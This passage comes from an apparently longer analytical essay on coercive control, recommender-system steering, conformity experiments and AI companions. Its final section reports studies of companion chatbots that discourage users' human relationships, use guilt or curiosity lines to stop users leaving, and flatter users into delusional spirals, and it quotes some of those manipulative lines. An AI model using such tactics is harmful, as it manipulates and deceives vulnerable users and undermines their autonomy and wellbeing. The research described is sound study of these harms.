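Exit costs also work on a chosen individual, whereas a persuasion programme with a low yield does not. Suppose the group wants to keep Clara, the widow with the large house, but knows nothing about her feelings. An exit cost of 2.33 gives a 99 per cent chance that she is unwilling to leave at a given moment. If the group knew that her *A* was 0.5, a cost just above 0.5 would be enough. A controller who lacks this knowledge can therefore compensate by imposing a cost much higher than most members would need. This secures only her presence,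 and she may believe none of the doctrine.

Rules that raise the barrier to leaving help the controller less if they also make the group worse to live in. Suppose a rule raises the barrier by 1 but makes life outside look better by 0.5. Then 31 per cent of members are willing to leave instead of 16. If it makes life outside look better by 1, the rule has no net effect. Barriers also differ between members. If they average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, independently of *A*, about 8 per cent are willing to leave instead of 2, many of them people with low barriers. The controller can discover both problems by counting departures, but to prevent the second without raising everybody's barriers, he would have to know whose were low.

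### Learning about people and steering them

A video platform that makes money when viewers watch its recommendations faces a similar choice. It can study each viewer's tastes, or it can shift those tastes until a crude guess is usually right. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call these strategies learning and steering. They build on *performative prediction*, a framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that affect the outcome they are about. A traffic forecast is an example, since drivers who see it may take another road.

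Suppose that 60 of 100 viewers prefer cookery videos and 40 prefer sport. A platform that uses their viewing histories might predict the preferences of 80 correctly. Another platform keeps no histories and recommends cookery to everyone. At first it is wrong about 40 viewers, but it also fills its front page with cookery, and after some months 90 viewers prefer cookery. Its recommendations are now right for those 90, without any data about individual viewers.

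Hardt and colleagues separate these effects in an equation. Write R(old, *f*) for the average error of a predictor *f* on people as they were before the platform used it, and R(new, *f*) for its average error on people as they are afterwards. The second quantity is the *performative risk*, and

R(new, *f*) = R(old, *f*) + [R(new, *f*) − R(old, *f*)]

For the cookery platform, this is 0.1 = 0.4 + (0.1 − 0.4). A platform that only learns tries to reduce the first term on the right, 0.4. One that steers people also takes into account the term in brackets, which is negative when people have moved towards the prediction.

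A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in people that it could cause by any action open to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy a firm gains from steering cannot exceed a fixed multiple of this power. A firm that can barely affect its users therefore has to learn about them. A firm with a lot of power can find out how to steer by experiment, such as by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and keeping the one that works better. The firm only has to compare two totals, so it doesn't need a theory of any single user.

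Their account of where the power comes from resembles the threshold model. For a simple market, they assume that people will change their behaviour to satisfy a firm only while the effort is worth less to them than the advantage of its service over the best alternative. If a platform's promotion is worth $100 a week to someone who makes videos, and a rival's is worth $70, the platform can get at most $30 worth of effort out of her each week. That limit falls to zero if the rival's promotion is also worth $100, and rises to $100 if there is no rival. A member of a coercive group whose friends, work and home are all inside it has a very poor alternative, so the leader can ask for a great deal.

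The same paper shows that knowing the individual helps, because a firm's power is greatest when it can set a separate rule for each person. For example, three people might post 1, 3 and 6 videos a week, each willing to add up to three more in return for promotion. The single rule that adds the most videos is to promote anyone who posts at least four. The first person then adds three videos, the second adds one and the third adds none, for a total of four. With personal targets of 4, 6 and 9, each adds three, for a total of nine.

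The platform can set those targets using only each person's current output, which it can count, and a shared limit of three. If the limits differed, it would also need to know how far each person would go before giving up, which is close to an individual model. So common rules can steer people, but in this setting a firm that knows them individually can steer them further.

### Whether control makes people more predictable

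The cookery platform predicted its viewers well because it had changed them. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) argues that social media algorithms already do this. An algorithm designed to maximise clicks can get them by showing users what they like, but it can get even more by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm may push users towards the extremes without anyone intending it.

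In the models above, shaping people's surroundings makes their behaviour easier to predict. Raising the exit cost from 0 to 2 increases the accuracy of a forecast that a given member will stay from 50 to 98 per cent, even though the forecaster learns nothing about the member. Under plain averaging with *w* = 0.9, two newcomers who start 0.6 apart are only 0.06 apart after 22 rounds. A group's timetable also makes behaviour predictable, since anyone who has read it knows where the members will be at a given time. But influence can also make a forecast less reliable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that outcomes can move away from a published prediction, as when a smoker gives up cigarettes after hearing that he is likely to develop heart disease.

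The clearest support for the idea that recommendation algorithms make people more predictable comes from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users, rewarding it for engagement over time. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, after which its later ones succeeded more reliably. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that an algorithm trained for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences to a single spot. An algorithm optimised only for the next choice had the same effect, but more weakly.

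In these simulations, an algorithm discovered the strategy without anybody programming it in. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed, so the results cannot show that the strategy works on people. Carroll and colleagues said that the extent of unwanted influence in practice had yet to be measured.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to estimate how hard it was for customers to change their tastes. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up a customer's ratings in a category, such as thrillers, between a time when they were unusually high for that customer and a later time when they were unusually low. Rystrøm takes more activity in between to mean that the change was harder. The barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the period.

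Rystrøm says this is no "smoking gun". The analysis covers about 50,000 of some 15 million customers, all of them very active and all of whom changed their tastes. It uses public ratings, whereas Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on what people browse and buy. It also doesn't compare Amazon with a bookshop that made no recommendations, so changes in the books on sale or in people's rating habits might explain the trend. Finally, slow change in a customer's taste is only indirect evidence that the customer is predictable.

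In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that TikTok herds its users into a few fixed tastes. They analysed donated viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos and observed 68 people as they browsed. Users spent most of a day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics changed often, and users liked the change. Recommendations became more individual over time and did not converge on whatever was popular. The researchers also predicted with 70 per cent accuracy whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, using their own software rather than TikTok's. That single figure cannot show whether people were becoming easier or harder to predict.

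Much of what Russell describes also has a simpler explanation. A contributor to the online discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* suggests that any gain from making people predictable would be tiny compared with the gain from serving their current tastes. Extreme political videos get clicks today, so an algorithm would promote them even if they had no effect on anyone's later behaviour. The contributor also points out that someone who discovers a new channel and watches it every week has become more predictable because of new information, even though what he wants hasn't changed.

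A better test would randomly assign users to an algorithm trained for long-term engagement or one trained for the next click. After some months, researchers would offer both groups the same neutral selection of videos and see whose choices they could predict more accurately. Russell's argument describes a real incentive, but its effect on people is unknown until somebody runs this test.

### Resistance, choice of contacts and private doubt

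In the two opinion models, pressure can only bring a person closer to the group or leave her where she is, but real people sometimes move away. Mr. Hu became more hostile to the cadres because they pressed him to denounce his father. People can also disregard what they hear. In the experiments in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), participants saw another person's answer and could then revise their own. Some kept their answer, some compromised and some adopted the other person's, depending partly on how confident both people were.

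*Bounded confidence* models assume that people ignore views too far from their own. In the version described in *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025), two people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a group controls all the contacts of a newcomer whose opinion is 0. If her contacts all express an opinion of 1, she never moves. If they express 0.4 until she has nearly reached it, then 0.8 and finally 1, she moves all the way to 1. A controller who does not know her threshold can take smaller steps, which should work on most people but will waste time on those who would have accepted larger ones. A course that reveals its doctrine gradually could have this effect even if its organisers chose the order for other reasons.

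The weights in these models are also fixed, as though people had no say in whom they listen to. In the averaging model's terms, the Barrytown student who met four fellow doubters while smoking at night had moved much of his trust from people who said 1 to people who were closer to 0. The organisers had controlled whom he sat with at lectures, but not whom he believed. Choice can also help a group, since a former member who seeks out other believers after leaving can keep a belief that would have faded under the averaging model.

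Private doubt is hard to represent in Friedkin and Johnsen's model because the same equation can describe two very different people. Usually, *x*(0) is the view a person started with and *x*(*t*) is the view she holds now. But *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) treats *x*(0) as a private opinion that never changes and *x*(*t*) as the opinion she expresses in public. If a newcomer with a susceptibility of 0.9 has reached an *x*(*t*) of 0.9, she is nearly a convert under the first interpretation, but under the second she repeats the doctrine in meetings and believes none of it. A controller who knows only her public statements would see 0.9 in both cases, and might find out which was true only once she was free to leave.

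## Experiments that changed part of what people saw or heard

No ethics committee would let researchers cut volunteers off from their friends, fill their days with lectures and punish their doubts to see how many came to believe a doctrine. But researchers can change just one part of people's surroundings, for example by paying television viewers to watch a different channel or seating a student among strangers who all give the same wrong answer. If they choose at random who gets the change, the people who get it and the people who don't differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference afterwards must come from the change.

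In the experiments below, researchers gave every participant the same treatment or applied one general rule to all of them. They did not try to predict how any particular participant would react, so any effects did not depend on such predictions.

### A unanimous group

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The six to eight other people in the room, all confederates of Asch, gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 students who faced such a group gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, each seated among five confederates. Participants made almost no mistakes when the confederates answered correctly, but gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time when the confederates answered incorrectly.

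These averages include a lot of resistance. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present their classic studies, notes that about three-quarters of Asch's participants gave in at least once, but roughly 68 per cent of answers were independent.

Asch also found that when one other person in the room gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often as when the group was unanimous. Models that simply average people's opinions understate this effect. A controller therefore has good reason to silence the last dissenter, even one whom few people like or trust.

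Much of this conformity was compliance. Some of Asch's participants told him that they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out, though others had begun to doubt their own eyes. Participants who could write their answers privately went along with the group much less. Franzen and Mader paid some participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell to 25 per cent. They did not ask what participants privately thought, but people who gave the right answer for a franc presumably knew it already. The remaining errors could have come from people who were unsure or who would rather lose a franc than look odd.

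Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment that helps to separate these motives. Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two confederates had answered wrongly. A reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Perhaps people conform on easy tasks to avoid friction, and on hard ones because they take other people's answers as evidence. The sample was small, but the distinction matters for coercive groups because newcomers can't check most doctrines the way they can check the length of a line.

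Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. When the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the group said they should not. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader consider this close to the result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between participants who heard a unanimous yes and those who heard a unanimous no. Nobody answered without a group, so the effect of either group alone may have been about half as large. The questions were also moderate, and many participants had probably never thought much about them.

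Some evidence suggests that groups change people's political beliefs as well as their public answers. In a 1955 study by Richard Crutchfield, 19 per cent of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of those who thought others agreed. They answered anonymously, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), 38 per cent of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Only 8 per cent did so after reading information that contradicted their view. These percentages are rough because the study had only 58 participants. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed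 after they had met a group that unanimously disagreed with them.

Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not predict which participants in Bern conformed, and of the five main personality traits only openness did. But someone who knew the results of earlier experiments could have forecast the overall error rate quite well. The rate might be higher among friends. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

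### Uncensored internet access for Beijing students

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, but in 2015 people could get round the blocks with software that was free or cost at most $25 a month. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, of whom 331 already used such software. They gave a random two-thirds of the others free access to it for 18 months. They also sent some of these students newsletters about foreign news sites for two months, and then four short quizzes over the next two. A correct answer earned $2.50, and students could find it within minutes through the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

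Access alone had very little effect. Only 53 per cent of the students given the software without encouragement activated it, whereas 86 per cent of those who won a free video-streaming account activated the account. Fewer than 5 per cent of the software's active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters alone did not change this, but the paid quizzes did, and students kept reading it after the payments ended. Over the following 14 months, the median encouraged student who had activated the software spent about six minutes a week on The New York Times.

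The students read only this small amount, but their opinions changed greatly. By the end, students with both access and encouragement rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent that year, 0.9 percentage points less than other students expected. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points from about 21 per cent. These averages include students who ignored the offer. Since 47 per cent of the encouraged group regularly read foreign news, the effect on those readers was roughly twice as large.

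Students in Beijing might have hidden their opinions from a survey, so Chen and Yang checked for this at the start. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought about the government. Both methods gave about the same estimate: 69 or 70 per cent lacked complete trust. The later differences are therefore probably differences in what students believed.

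Censorship can work even when people are able to get around it. Most students knew that the government censored the internet, and many could have bypassed the controls. Chen and Yang think the main reason they didn't was that they assumed foreign news would add little to what they already knew, and they would have had to read some to find out that this was wrong. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." News also spread slowly between students. Chen and Yang estimate that a student who had learned about a censored event passed it on to a given roommate about 13 per cent of the time.

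A visible block can lead people to read the blocked source more. In April 2016, the Chinese authorities blocked The Economist after it criticised the country's leaders. Students who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading it.

The students' new opinions lasted while they had free access to the source. Because that access continued until just before the final survey, the experiment did not test whether the opinions would last without it.

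### New politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics course whose stated aim was to shape students' beliefs. Provinces adopted it in different years, so students who entered high school one year apart could spend three years with different textbooks. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this as a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers decide who gets the treatment. They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. For each province, they compared students who started high school before the change with those who started after it, then subtracted the difference between the same two entry years in provinces whose textbooks had stayed the same.

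The new course moved several attitudes in the direction the government wanted. Students who took it trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th. The researchers surveyed students up to four years after they left school, and the effect was about as large among older students as among recent school-leavers.

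The course failed in other areas. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but their attitudes moved slightly the other way. Their sense of national identity did not change significantly.

Students might have been repeating what they had learned for an exam. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking about opinions that no exam had tested, such as how far students trusted the police, and the answers covered the whole scale. The low response rate, 18.6 per cent, is a more serious concern. The researchers later persuaded 347 of the students who had not replied to fill in the survey on paper. In this group, the effect had the same sign as before on eight of twelve measures. This is weak support, since at least eight would match about 19 per cent of the time if each sign were random. However, the results for trust in government were similar in size to the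 original ones.

The effects are small partly because both groups grew up under the same government, read the same censored press and took a compulsory politics course. The difference between them therefore shows only the effect of changing the textbook. A comparison with students who had never had political education might have found much larger effects, but there were no such students in China.

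### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that often watched Fox News, a conservative American channel, and rarely watched its rival CNN. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that 763 people took part, who had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla offered a random 40 per cent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks that September. They watched an average of 5.8 hours a week and had to pass quizzes about the programmes. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly.

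The first follow-up survey began three days after the payments stopped. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated their warmth towards Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer" scale. They did not change party, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

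The viewers became more likely to think that Fox would keep quiet about Trump's mistakes, though they did not come to like CNN any better. Broockman and Kalla attribute the results to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel leaves out news that would embarrass its own side. These viewers might have rejected an argument for Joe Biden, but many of them had not heard how America's infection rate compared with other countries'. If this is right, a controller can influence members a good deal by leaving things out, without working out which arguments each member would resist.

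Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and their opinions had largely returned to where they started, although Kalla called the later data inconclusive. Something similar had happened to most released prisoners. But Broockman and Kalla did not randomly choose who returned to Fox, so the changes in opinion might have faded even without that return, as viewers forgot what they had seen or as the election made it less relevant.

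The treatment was also weaker than "switching channels" suggests. According to the researchers, as quoted by Truth or Fiction, they did not tell anyone to stop watching Fox, so viewers could have recorded it for later. Everyone in the experiment had also agreed beforehand to watch a new channel for money, which many devoted Fox viewers might have refused to do.

### Reordering social media feeds

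A social media company decides the order in which users see posts, and a change to its sorting rule affects millions of people at once. Each user still sees different posts, because the platform tailors the feed to their interests, but an experimenter can apply the same new rule to everyone.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reviews experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. The platforms' ranking and resharing features strongly affected which political posts people saw and engaged with, but had much less effect on their attitudes. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 users on each platform, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of ranked by the algorithm. Their polarisation did not measurably change.

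Researchers have had more success when they target the most hostile posts. In a ten-day experiment published in 2025, a browser extension moved posts that expressed contempt for political opponents or for democracy up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 users. People who saw more of these posts became more hostile to the other party, and people who saw fewer became less hostile, with a shift of roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale.

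*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ordering feeds on 9,386 users recruited between July and October 2024. Four were meant to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Three of the ten main outcomes specified in advance changed significantly: polarisation, users' good experiences on the platform and time spent there. If the outcomes were independent and the new orderings had no effect, three or more would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only about 1 per cent of the time. The new orderings therefore probably had some effect, but they had no clear effect on support for political violence, empathy between groups or political knowledge.

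### How long the changes lasted

The experiments used different scales, so their effects are hard to rank. It is easier to compare how long people were exposed, what else they could see and whether the change lasted.

| What changed | Exposure | What people kept | Typical effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of everyone else in a room | Under an hour | Their whole life outside the room | A third of answers wrong | Not measured in Bern |
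| Access to foreign news, with paid quizzes | About 6 minutes a week for over a year | Chinese media, friends, family | Trust in government down 1.6 points out of 10 | Lasted while access continued |
| Politics textbooks | Three years of school | Other media, friends, family | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations | Up to four years after school |
| Television news | About 6 hours a week for four weeks | Fox News if they wanted it, friends, family | 6 or 7 percentage points on some questions | Mostly gone after two months |
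| Order of posts in a feed | Ten days to several months | All other sources, friends, family | None to about 2 points out of 100 | Unclear |

What people heard afterwards may explain this pattern better than the hours of exposure do. The students in Beijing spent far less time on foreign news than the Fox viewers spent on CNN, yet their new opinions lasted longer. The students could go on reading The New York Times, while the Fox viewers returned to a channel that contradicted CNN. Graduates of the new politics course went on living among newspapers and broadcasts that largely agreed with it. A belief may last for as long as a person's surroundings support it, or at least do not contradict it, but this is a conjecture based on only three cases, which differ in many other ways.

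### From partial to near-total control

None of these experiments controlled people's surroundings nearly as much as a prison or an isolated commune can. The paid CNN viewers spent about 5 per cent of their waking hours watching the channel, assuming they were awake for 16 hours a day. They watched about 23 hours over the whole month, less than half the time a Chinese prisoner might spend in lectures in one week. They could also complain about CNN to their husbands and wives, and stop watching whenever they liked.

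A 6-point shift in opinions from 5.8 hours a week doesn't imply a 58-point shift from 56 hours. The true figure could be much lower, because the first few hours contain most of the new facts and later ones largely repeat them. It could also be higher if losing the last independent source matters more than losing the first. Asch's experiments support this second possibility, since participants rarely gave in with one ally in the room and made roughly four times as many errors once the ally was removed. An experiment in which people keep their friends may therefore miss most of the effect of losing them.

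Chen and Yang's results offer some evidence about tighter control because their experiment loosened it, giving people whose news the state already censored access to some of what was blocked. The fall in trust suggests that censorship had been sustaining at least part of that trust. But The New York Times has its own view of China, so some of the fall may have come from exposure to that view rather than from weaker censorship.

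Controllers also restrict several channels at once, and nobody knows whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Researchers could test this on a residential course with volunteers who remained free to leave, randomly assigning them access to outside news, phone calls to friends, both or neither. If losing both had a larger effect than the two separate losses added together, the channels would reinforce each other. The trial would have to be large, because measuring the extra effect of the combination as precisely as the average effect of one channel takes four times as many people.

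The small effects are still evidence against the claim that a television channel or an algorithm can take over people's minds by itself. Each controls only part of what people see or hear, and partial control changed most people's opinions a little or not at all. Even in Asch's experiment, where the experimenter controlled what everyone else in the room said, about two-thirds of the answers were independent. The Chinese government wrote the politics textbooks, set the exams and censored the press for years, but its students came out slightly less concerned about the environment than before. Near-total control may work far better, but anyone who believes this has to show that the extra hours, the loss of friends or the barriers to leaving make the difference.

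## Observations of AI companions: information, contacts and routine

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies sell apps such as Replika and Character.AI for this purpose, and some people form similar relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A companion can answer questions about the world, comment on the user's friends and send messages throughout the day, so it can affect all three channels of the user's milieu, which are information, contacts and routine. It doesn't fully control any of them, because the user can still talk to other people and read the rest of the internet.

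Most of the research in this section consists of interviews with users and analyses of their chats. These methods can show what a companion wrote and how the user replied, but researchers need randomised trials to learn how these conversations affected the user's life.

### The user's other relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were in a romantic relationship with an AI companion or had ended one. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some of the companions' messages worked against users' relationships with other people. When one woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend, it asked why she had "another man". She started calling him her best friend, and the companion replied slightly more warmly. When she travelled to the boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications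 asking why she was with someone else. When another woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand her.

Like Father Luca with his judge, the woman found out by trial which answer would please, but she kept the boyfriend.

Other messages encouraged human contact. When a Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, but added that she would always have the companion until then.

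Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to cling to their users. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that users received messages of this kind. They did not examine how the companies had trained or instructed the systems, and some of the messages plausibly have another source. For example, one companion threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it, but it was playing a character that a user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. The participants also came from online forums and chose which excerpts to share.

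Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for similar problems in donated chat histories. They analysed 114 transcripts from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. Three to five people read each transcript and checked it for 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance. The researchers based the list partly on research on harmful relationships between people. Their definition of lost autonomy, for example, draws on a description of coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other's life.

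The researchers found at least one of the overreliance behaviours in 72 transcripts (63 per cent) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5 per cent). The larger figure is less worrying than it sounds because the most common behaviour, found in 58 of the 72, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is what the apps are for. Signs that the companion was displacing other people were much rarer. In five transcripts the user described the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, and in five the user expressed less need for human company. Two transcripts showed a loss of autonomy. None showed isolation, which the researchers defined as separation from other people that the relationship with the AI caused or worsened.

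Even if the 114 transcripts had come from a random sample of users, finding no isolation in them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Transcripts can also miss isolation, because a user who has stopped ringing an old friend may never mention it to the chatbot, and many of the histories were too short to show a gradual withdrawal. Among the 63 users whose messages had usable timestamps, the median history covered only a tenth of a day.

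Withdrawal from other people does appear in a lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and gave up offline activities. Even if both happened, it would be hard to tell whether the attachment caused the withdrawal or he was already unhappy and withdrawing. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose judging such cases by comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared without a companion, and with a more responsibly designed one. They suggest that a companion that jealously discouraged human contact could isolate its user, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

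Users seldom report this kind of harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 highest-ranked posts from the Reddit forum of the same name, which has more than 27,000 members. A language model labelled the posts and found avoidance of real relationships in 4.3 per cent and emotional dependence in 9.5 per cent. A second model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's, so these figures are rough. The forum also exists to support such relationships. Someone whose marriage had suffered would have little reason to post there and might get few votes, so the low rates are weak evidence that harm is rare among users in general.

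### The user's day and the moment of leaving

A coercive group can fill its members' days with a timetable, while AI companions take up time through many small invitations to continue. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported that their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. One student's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and to tell it that night how everything had gone. Another time, when he mentioned that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. When another participant said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it kept asking whether she meant it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also describes chatbots that encourage people to keep using them by acting as if they had an emotional stake in the relationship.

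Some of these invitations also make money. One woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companions respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion in each conversation before saying goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. For instance, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish,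 which promotes wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation every time, so each companion app had only a few lines of small talk to draw on when it replied to the goodbye. The audit does not show whether the companies wrote these tactics into the apps' instructions or the underlying models learned them from human writing.

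De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and choose one of three ways to say goodbye. The companion answered with one fixed line, which depended only on the participant's randomly assigned group. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

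| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user then stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
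| It needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative line kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The most effective line aroused curiosity, and it did not make people more inclined to quit the app. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative line, and about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. One user, whose companion had "grabbed" them, suggested that they might talk again after eight that evening.

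The effect on an individual user is small, at most about 80 extra seconds. If it were the same outside the experiment, a company whose users said goodbye a million times a day would gain almost 23,000 hours of use a day. The company could expect that total without knowing which users would stay. But its companions could try to delay users only when they said goodbye, which happened in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in the three real-world datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

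Getting to know the user did not help either, at least over a short period. In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the curiosity line worked equally well on both groups. An appeal to guilt might depend more on a long relationship, which cannot form in 15 minutes.

### The chatbot as a check on beliefs

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. The New York Times, which examined the transcript, reported that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real and received reassurance each time. He stopped believing in it after he described the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and got the reply that it was almost certainly false.

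Brooks checked what ChatGPT told him, as Lifton thought people need to be able to do, but he kept checking it with ChatGPT. Nobody had cut him off from other sources, but for three weeks he gave their silence or absence less weight than ChatGPT's answers. One other source was then enough to end his belief.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT. The researchers drew up 28 codes to classify what users and chatbots wrote, and used a language model to apply them. The model's codes matched those chosen by the majority of human readers on 78 per cent of a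 sample of messages.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or went along with the user's ideas. This category is very broad and includes messages that merely summed up what the user had written, so a narrower category is more informative. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for example by telling one person that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". They sometimes explained away evidence against a belief, and sometimes claimed to understand the user as nobody else did. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot described itself as sentient or as having feelings.

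Conversations also tended to go on about twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people may have turned to romance in conversations they already wanted to continue.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users. The chatbots may have flattered other users just as much, in which case flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people lost touch with reality. Flattery could still have been necessary, as the Unification Church's workshops may have been for the few who joined.

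*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such episodes. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

Nobody knows how common these cases are. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate does not show how many became ill, or more ill, because of the chatbot. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of causing dependency, delusions and suicides. These are allegations, and seven cases are not enough to estimate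 how often such harm occurs.

### Whether agreement requires a model of the user

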